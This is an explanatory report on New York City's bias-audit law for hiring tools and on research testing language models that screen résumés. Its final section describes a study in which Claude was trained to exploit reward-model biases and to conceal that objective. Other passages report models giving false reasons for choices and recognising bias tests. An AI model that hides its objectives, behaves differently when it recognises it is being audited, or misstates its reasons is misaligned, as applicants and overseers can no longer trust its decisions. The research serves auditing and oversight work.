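The law applies only to jobs located at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and to remote jobs attached to a city office. Software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply is exempt because those people haven't yet applied for a position, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

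### Selection rates and scoring rates

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and during the audit must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

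If the tool selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who moved forward or received a given classification. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its applicants who scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio.

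The auditor repeats the calculation for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and their 14 combinations, which makes 23 ratios.

Using the median lets auditors calculate impact ratios without knowing any employer's cutoff. But few employers advance exactly half of their applicants, and impact ratios usually fall as cutoffs rise. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other group score above the combined median, so the audit's impact ratio is 0.85. An employer that interviews only the top 10% of applicants would interview 11.7% of the higher-scoring group and 8.3% of the other, a ratio of about 0.7 rather than the published 0.85.

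### A worked audit table

The department's rule includes a sample audit of a tool that screens résumés, with data that a vendor collected from several employers. These are the figures by race and ethnicity, with the rates recalculated to one decimal place:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
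| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. The city doesn't require a significance test. The one that Bommasani and colleagues used would give a z of 2.6 for the difference between White and Black applicants, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a reader who checks only for ratios below 0.8 would miss it.

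The lowest impact ratio for any combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, compared with 52.2% of White men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule allows an auditor to leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. This exclusion is statistically sensible because ratios for such small groups are mostly noise, but it also means that the auditor could publish this audit without its only ratio below 0.8. The summary would still have to give the group's size, its selection rate, and a reason for the exclusion.

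The calculations leave out another 250 people the tool assessed, whose sex or race was unknown. If their racial mix matched everyone else's, about 38 of them would be Black. The ratio for Black applicants would fall to 0.77 if the tool had rejected all 38, and rise to 0.94 if it had selected them all. In the extreme case where all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 (with the White rate unchanged). The rule requires the auditor to report how many people were left out, but not how much including them could change the results.

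### Whose data the auditor uses

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real applicants or employees. These records may come from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution, so a large retailer's records could far outnumber a small bank's. Pooling can also hide adverse impact in individual positions, as the pymetrics data showed.

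If there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data. The department has not defined that phrase or set a standard for test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from. The department forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex with software, as the HireVue researchers did from video stills. An employer that never asked applicants about race and sex therefore has to use other employers' records or test data.

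### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants left out because their sex or race was unknown, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. The employer must keep it online for at least six months after last using the tool.

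Applicants who live in the city must also get at least 10 business days' notice of the job qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. This requirement is the closest the law comes to making an employer declare what a tool selects for, but an employer can write "dependability" without any evidence that the score measures it.

The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but the department's rule doesn't require employers to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this by describing the notice as telling people about a right to opt out.

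Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. The paper puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation.

### What the law leaves out

The law's most important omission is validity. Neither the auditor nor the employer has to show that scores predict job performance or measure the characteristics listed in the notice, or even identify the outcome the vendor trained the model to predict.

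The law sets no pass mark either. The department confirms that it requires no particular action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The department's rule includes a second sample audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", which shows large gaps between groups. Among Hispanic men, 75% scored above the median, compared with 35% of White men and 25% of Asian women, giving ratios of 0.47 and 0.33. Each group has only 12 to 20 people, so chance could explain much of the difference. But an employer that posted these figures would have met the audit requirement and could keep using the tool. The law would not require it to explain how "culture fit" relates to the work, though the term could easily mean resemblance to current staff.

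The department based its calculations on the federal *Uniform Guidelines* but left out the requirement that employers with a low ratio provide evidence that the selection procedure is job-related.

The audits also omit age and disability. A tool that rejected everyone over 50 could have impact ratios close to 1 in every category if the groups that auditors compare were similar in age. Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on the city's draft rules and, according to *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, found that industry lobbying had shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the lack of attention to characteristics other than race and sex.

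### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice. Gerchick and colleagues give the study's count as 13 unique audit reports, possibly because some employers posted the same report.

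The students found no audit for 95% of employers, but people outside a company can't tell whether it broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Some explanations involve no violation. The employer may not use a tool the law covers, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply because a person has the final say. It may have notified applicants by email, which the law allows, or posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. Other explanations involve a violation. Some employers may never have heard of the law, or may be using a tool while they wait for an auditor. Others may have an audit and prefer to keep it private.

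An employer whose audit finds a low impact ratio has good reason not to publish it. Rejected applicants could use the result as evidence in a discrimination suit, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish such evidence to comply with a local law.

The published results are hard to interpret because employers whose tools do badly may be less likely to publish. Gerchick and colleagues report that the audits in the student study contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers have tools that pass the four-fifths rule and 100 have tools that fail it. If 20 employers with passing tools publish their audits and only one with a failing tool does, about 95% of the published audits will show a passing tool, although half of all the tools fail. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers'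 discretion may explain the high ratios they found. It is also possible that most tools do have ratios above 0.8, and the published audits aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues did a much longer search, in which six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits of tools from 22 vendors, and published their data and code. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the team hadn't saved copies.

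Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If every audit had 23 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favored White applicants over a non-White group by enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The rest showed no clear pattern in which group was disadvantaged.

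Missing data cast more doubt on the results than the low ratios do. In 83% of audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record, and in several audits they far outnumbered the applicants who did. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios, in the same way as for the 250 people in the sample audit. When they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, which they accept is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that people with missing data had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure was 28%. The second figure is more useful, and it is still high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 often can't be relied on.

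Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some of the test data were worthless. One auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 for any tool. Another set produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

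When an audit pooled data from several employers, it was hard to tell whose applicants it described. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. This may well be legal, but someone applying to JetBlue can't learn from such a report how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants. For 62% of audits, the researchers couldn't find out what job the tool was for.

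The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so it can't exceed 1. But 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Companies still made strong claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some that lacked demographic data for the great majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

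Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, but auditors have described similar problems. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of those interviews, the auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law was written so loosely that bad actors could choose favorable data or comply in name only.

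### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The fullest account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits under the law and so has a stake in stricter enforcement. DLA Piper's account agrees on the main points.

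The department relied mainly on complaints but received hardly any, partly because people who tried to complain often couldn't. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

If an employer doesn't give notice that it uses a model, rejected applicants also have no way of finding out and can't complain about it, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint.

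The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some attempt to comply, and 17 potential violations is a lot for such a group. Some companies may have had more than one, so the count doesn't show that more than half of them broke the law. Neither the department's count nor the Comptroller's includes employers that use a covered tool but have published no audit.

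In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits every year, and more use of the technology office's expertise. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

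The department's defense is weak. Its complaint line didn't work, and its own reviews missed most of what other auditors found in the same documents, so it had little chance of detecting widespread non-compliance if there was any. Limited resources are a better defense. The department enforces much of the city's consumer law, and to show that an employer needs an audit, it has to establish how much weight recruiters gave a score.

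Accounts differ on whether the department may look for violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner early in 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division for complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. The firm advises companies to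 list the automated employment decision tools they use.

The department could now check a vendor's data properly if it chose to, but no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed three key developments for employers that use AI, and the one about New York City was still the Comptroller's audit.

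The rules haven't changed either. In late August 2026, the department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still presented the 2021 law and the original rule and mentioned no amendment.

The City Council has shown more interest in AI than in fixing its bias audit law. The Council's Local Law 25, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. On October 5 the Council held its first citywide hearing on AI, where Levine testified. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that a strategy Levine set out the week before emphasized enforcing existing laws.

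The hearing covered ten bills. In testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the package would burden businesses with broad definitions, undefined standards and overlapping penalties. The definitions it singled out, such as "chatbot" and "AI advertisement", suggest that much of the package concerns uses of AI other than hiring.

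### Is the law worth keeping?

The best argument for the law is that its figures would otherwise have stayed private. Researchers now have a public dataset of 116 audits, and 11 organizations have experience conducting them. Many of the faults are also easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format, permanent copies of old audits, and ratios calculated at the cutoffs employers actually use. They also recommend that auditors report how the tool treated applicants whose race or sex is unknown, which would take almost no extra work because the scores already exist.

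These changes would do little about null compliance. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit before using a covered tool, but an employer that considers its tool exempt would still register nothing. The city could instead require every large employer to file a short statement listing the scoring tools it uses and explaining, for each one without an audit, why it believes the law doesn't apply. The department could then check those reasons. At present an employer takes on more legal risk by publishing an honest but unflattering audit than by publishing nothing, which has so far carried almost none.

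A more basic objection is that the law requires audits to report impact ratios but not validity, so an employer can improve its published results by making its tool worse at predicting job performance. Suppose two equally large groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, and the tool has a validity coefficient of 0.30. The audit would report an impact ratio of about 0.67. If the vendor adds random noise with the same standard deviation as the scores, the gap between the groups shrinks to about 0.35 standard deviations and the ratio rises to 0.75, but the validity coefficient falls to about 0.21.

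The law is therefore a reasonable start on measuring adverse impact, but it does not help employers find out whether a tool selects good workers. A modest amendment could help by requiring the published summary to state what outcome the vendor trained the model to predict and, if anyone has measured it, the uncorrected correlation between scores and job performance. Vendors already know what they trained their models to predict. An employer would learn more about the tool from a summary that read "trained to recognize current employees; correlation with performance not measured" than from all 23 impact ratios.

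## Language models that screen résumés: tests with matched applications

New York's bias audits depend on records that only employers and vendors have. Outsiders can test general-purpose language models more easily, because the developers sell access to anyone. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies screen résumés with these models without adapting them to hiring, though business secrecy makes this hard to check. In tests, the better models usually identify which applicant is more qualified on paper, but the effect of applicants' names varies by model and task. Many models also strongly favor text written by a language model, a preference unrelated to the job.

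### From fictitious applicants to paired tests

The method comes from field experiments on human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names common among White Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused the gap. Selection rates for real applicants can't show the effect of a name, because real applicants differ in many other ways.

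An auditor can give a language model the same application twice with only the name changed, and repeat this thousands of times. A recruiter would notice the duplicates. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 such pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs in which the model accepted only one applicant would divide about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

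The same design works for any feature an auditor can edit. The decision should stay the same if the feature is irrelevant to the job, and should favor the applicant who has it if it is a qualification the job requires.

### Can a model recognize the better-qualified applicant?

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and sorted the qualifications in each into required and preferred. For each job, a language model wrote a résumé that had exactly the required qualifications. The model then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared résumés in pairs, in random order, and could choose either applicant or abstain.

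| Model | Correct choice, one difference | Two differences | Three differences | Share of errors that were abstentions | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
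| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, and the higher figure is for résumés that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The last column covers only software jobs.

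The paper's "criterion validity" is its correct-choice rate, not a correlation with job performance, so a rate of 0.93 can't be compared with the correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews.

GPT-4o-mini mostly abstained when it failed, so its rate of 0.50 does not indicate random guessing. If 93% of its errors on these pairs were abstentions, it chose the weaker applicant in only about 3.5% of pairs and was right about 93% of the time when it did choose. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B chose the weaker applicant in 23% of pairs with one difference, despite its higher rate of 0.64. Castleman and colleagues argue that abstaining is the safer mistake because a person can review the case, but this is true only if the employer has someone review it.

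Other pairs had equal qualifications and differed only in signals of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association for Black women. The right answer for these pairs was to abstain. Llama 3.3 70B did so 96% of the time, but it also abstained on many unequal pairs, so the 96% overstates how well it recognized equal pairs. Gemma 3 12B usually chose the better applicant in unequal pairs, but it also chose a winner in 63% of the equal pairs. Models sometimes gave false reasons for these choices, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

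The team also took real résumés from a Reddit forum and edited their qualifications in the same way. For software jobs, the average correct-choice rate was 0.09 lower than with the synthetic résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.72 to 0.43. The team used only 10 real résumés per role, so the figures for individual models are rough, but the average drop suggests that tidy synthetic résumés make the task too easy. Rewording the instructions by hand lowered the average rate by 0.06 and Gemma's by 0.27.

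### Newer models and the order of résumés

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same approach on four open-weight models (models that anyone can download), most of them newer than those in the table. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked 15 experts to check the intended order of the résumés. The experts' average agreement was 81%. Experts don't always accept that one more listed skill makes someone a better applicant, so a model can lose points for a defensible choice.

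All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so they didn't necessarily choose the weaker résumé the rest of the time. When the models compared four résumés, the strongest did best when it came last. An employer that enters résumés in the order they arrive could therefore be selecting partly for late applications.

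Scoring each résumé separately avoids this problem, and scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. Scores also aren't comparable between models. The cutoff that best matched each model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so an employer that switches models but keeps its cutoff may reject more or fewer applicants.

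Scores can still depend on presentation when a model scores each résumé separately. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote invented résumés in a wordier style, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, or with the layout errors that file conversion causes. Automated checks confirmed that the rewritten résumés kept the required facts and added no new skills. The rewriting changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of the models' comparisons between two applicants. These figures somewhat overstate the practical problem, because about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally strong applicants, where a tiny change in score is enough to change the outcome. The models were also small and old, with at most 8 billion parameters.

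No one seems to have published comparable tests of qualifications for the newest closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Larger and newer models generally did better in Castleman and colleagues' test, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Which names do models favor?

Studies of names on résumés have found bias both for and against women and Black applicants. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found racial and gender disparities when language models matched résumés to jobs. Castleman and colleagues contrast this with their own results, in which the disparities mostly favored women and Black applicants.

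One explanation is that the models changed. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite fictional applicants for entry-level US jobs to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White-sounding names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White-sounding names, and seven favored Black-sounding names even after a correction for multiple tests, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models favored women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

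Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias and then improved their methods. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and a single model is a weak basis for conclusions about 2023. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues that had already found favoritism toward women and minorities.

The results also depend on what the model is asked to do. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, most chose White men least often, although GPT-5 was nearly even. When the models could abstain, they still chose women more often than men, but for software jobs they chose White applicants more often than Black ones. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were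 up to three times as likely to hire them. But the models recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar a man would get. An auditor who tested only hiring decisions would have concluded that these models favored women.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six open-weight models. "Agentic" wording, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered women's scores, and "communal" wording, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the effect. Advertisements with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White applicants. A model that passes a test with one employer's advertisements could therefore fail with another's.

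Vohra and Ravikiran ran the most careful test of recent models, covering five, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study by Lukk (2026) found that models favored minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this pattern in hiring, lending or medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out an average gap as large as one point. The result is reassuring about these five models, but the study used only 12 basic profiles per field, and names were the only signal of race and sex.

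### When a model recognizes the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the standard paired test. When they asked the models to rank one profile submitted under four names, the models ranked them as tied every time. When they then asked what the request had been for, the models' answers identified it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because a tie is the correct answer for identical qualifications, and they also always declared one when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. But the test can't distinguish a model that ignores names from one that behaves well because it has recognized an audit. The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker profiles and balancing the names across them over many rankings. The models then mentioned bias testing only 2% of the time,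 and the rankings still showed no significant effect of race.

An average gap near zero can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black-sounding names by only 3.0 points in Gao and colleagues' test, but its decision changed with the name in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Most of these changes canceled out in the average, but each one meant that an applicant would have been accepted or rejected because of their name. Roy and colleagues likewise found no significant overall difference when they compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, yet one model gave two versions of the same résumé scores of 55 and 78.

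Employers may also ask a model to summarize résumés for a later decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly a million such summaries. Changing the applicant's name left the facts largely the same but somewhat altered the praise and criticism, mainly in the most extreme cases. When another model judged the summaries in a simulation, this variation made its decisions unstable without consistently harming one group. An audit of average differences could miss this instability. An auditor should therefore report how often changing a name changes the decision, as well as which group gains on average.

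### Models that favor their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to screen those résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favors applicants who used the same model. They took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools became common and had each of nine models write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé. They then gave each model its own summary alongside the original and asked it to choose the stronger one.

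Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries. The five larger models had an estimated bias of 67% to 82%, after adjustment for features of the writing such as length, vocabulary and tone. Bias here is the share of the time a model would choose its own summary minus the share it would choose the person's. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. Three of the models also kept choosing their own summaries when human judges thought the person's was better written.

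Some models' apparent self-preference may partly be a preference for the way language models write, whichever one wrote the text. GPT-4o chose summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V3, over its own. The biases were also generally much smaller and inconsistent when models compared their own text with another model's instead of a person's. Either way, a person who writes without a model's help is at a disadvantage.

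Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five people's résumés in two versions, one with the original summary and one with a summary the model wrote, and the model picked four of the ten. The versions with its own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect in real hiring is probably smaller, because real applicants differ in qualifications, which would often outweigh style. In the main experiment, the models saw only the summaries, typically about 50 words long, and no job description. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

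The researchers tried two remedies:

| Model | Bias at first | After an instruction to ignore who wrote the text | After a majority vote with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but it may also make the system much worse at picking the better-qualified applicant. If the two small models voted at random, the large model's choice would win unless both voted against it, which would happen a quarter of the time. This would cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%, but it would weaken every other preference just as much. A model that picks the better-qualified applicant 96% of the time would do so only 73% of the time. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their remedies affected the choice of better applicants, and an employer should do so before using either one.

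Self-preference is an example of an undeclared feature. Nobody chose it, and the fact that a particular model worded a summary is not evidence of how well the applicant works, since the same person could have submitted either version. A bias audit may not reveal it. Suppose a tool advances 60% of applicants who used the same model as the employer and 30% of everyone else. If half the men and half the women used that model, the tool advances 45% of each group, and the impact ratio is 1.00. Even if 60% of the men but only 40% of the women used it, the ratio is 0.88, which still satisfies the four-fifths rule. A paired test that changes only the writing would expose the preference.

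### A vendor compares its model with general ones

Vendors argue that a model built for hiring works better than a general one. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Match Score, a model sold by the hiring software company Eightfold, with nine general models on about 10,000 real applications. All four authors work for Eightfold.

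Match Score ranked a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models. It also had higher impact ratios. Its lowest for any racial group was 0.957, while the general models' lowest ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

The study counted applicants as "successful" if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, so it measured agreement with employers' decisions, not job performance. Unlike the general models, Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data and may have repeated recruiters' preferences. The applications came from Eightfold's own bias audit data, so recruiters may well have seen Match Score's ratings before deciding. If the ratings swayed them, as the algorithm's recommendations swayed recruiters in Cowgill's experiment, Match Score helped produce the outcomes it was supposed to predict.

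The general models had low impact ratios even though Eightfold had removed names from the résumés. The models may have responded to other signs of race or to real differences in experience, but the study didn't use matched applications, so we can't tell which. A model can therefore pass every test of names and still have adverse impact on real applicants.

### Do the scores predict job performance?

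No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated a general language model's résumé scores with applicants' later job performance, so the evidence on whether such models select good workers is indirect.

Some researchers compare models with human reviewers instead. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (2025) found only a slight correlation between GPT-4's ratings of 736 résumés and people's ratings. That could count in GPT-4's favor if the people were poor judges, which they may have been. In *Resumes for Selection*, Zhang, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later performance and turnover for 40 nurses in the United States and 204 sales workers in China. The correlations were low, around 0.04 to 0.07, and not statistically significant. Giving the reviewers a more structured method didn't help. With 204 people, the margin of error is about 0.14 either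 way, so the ratings might have had modest validity. But the researchers also found that résumés contain little information about how well people did their previous jobs, which limits what a language model can learn from them.

A dissertation by Couvillion (2025), *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, comes closer to the missing study. Language models scored the workplace skills of 103 employees taking part-time business courses in China, and these scores improved the prediction of an outcome more than scores from a model trained for the purpose. But the employees were not job applicants, and the sample was small.

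There is better evidence for models trained for selection. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews studies in which such models scored applications, written exercises and interviews. One model scored schoolteachers' applications and predicted their performance and turnover. Campion puts the typical uncorrected correlation between such models' scores and job performance at about 0.20, similar to that of mental ability tests. The review also gives a corrected figure of 0.40 for those tests, well above Sackett and colleagues' revised estimate of 0.31. Applications can therefore contain useful information when a model learns from actual performance. It is not known whether a general model finds the same information in an ordinary résumé. A large employer could get a first answer cheaply by having the model score the old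 résumés of people it hired and comparing the scores with their performance records.

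## Looking inside a language model for an objective it does not state

A paired test shows whether a language model responds to a name or a writing style, but only if the auditor thinks of testing that feature. The result also holds outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there, which a model with a concealed goal may not do. AI safety researchers have studied this problem by training models to have hidden objectives and asking auditors to find them. In the best-known exercise, one team could only exchange messages with the model, which is the most access that most employers have, and it failed to find the objective. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded.

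### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A *reward model* predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers train chatbots to earn high scores from it. Because its predictions are imperfect, a chatbot can earn high scores with answers that help nobody.

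The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. One, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases in its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding it fitted the objective, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

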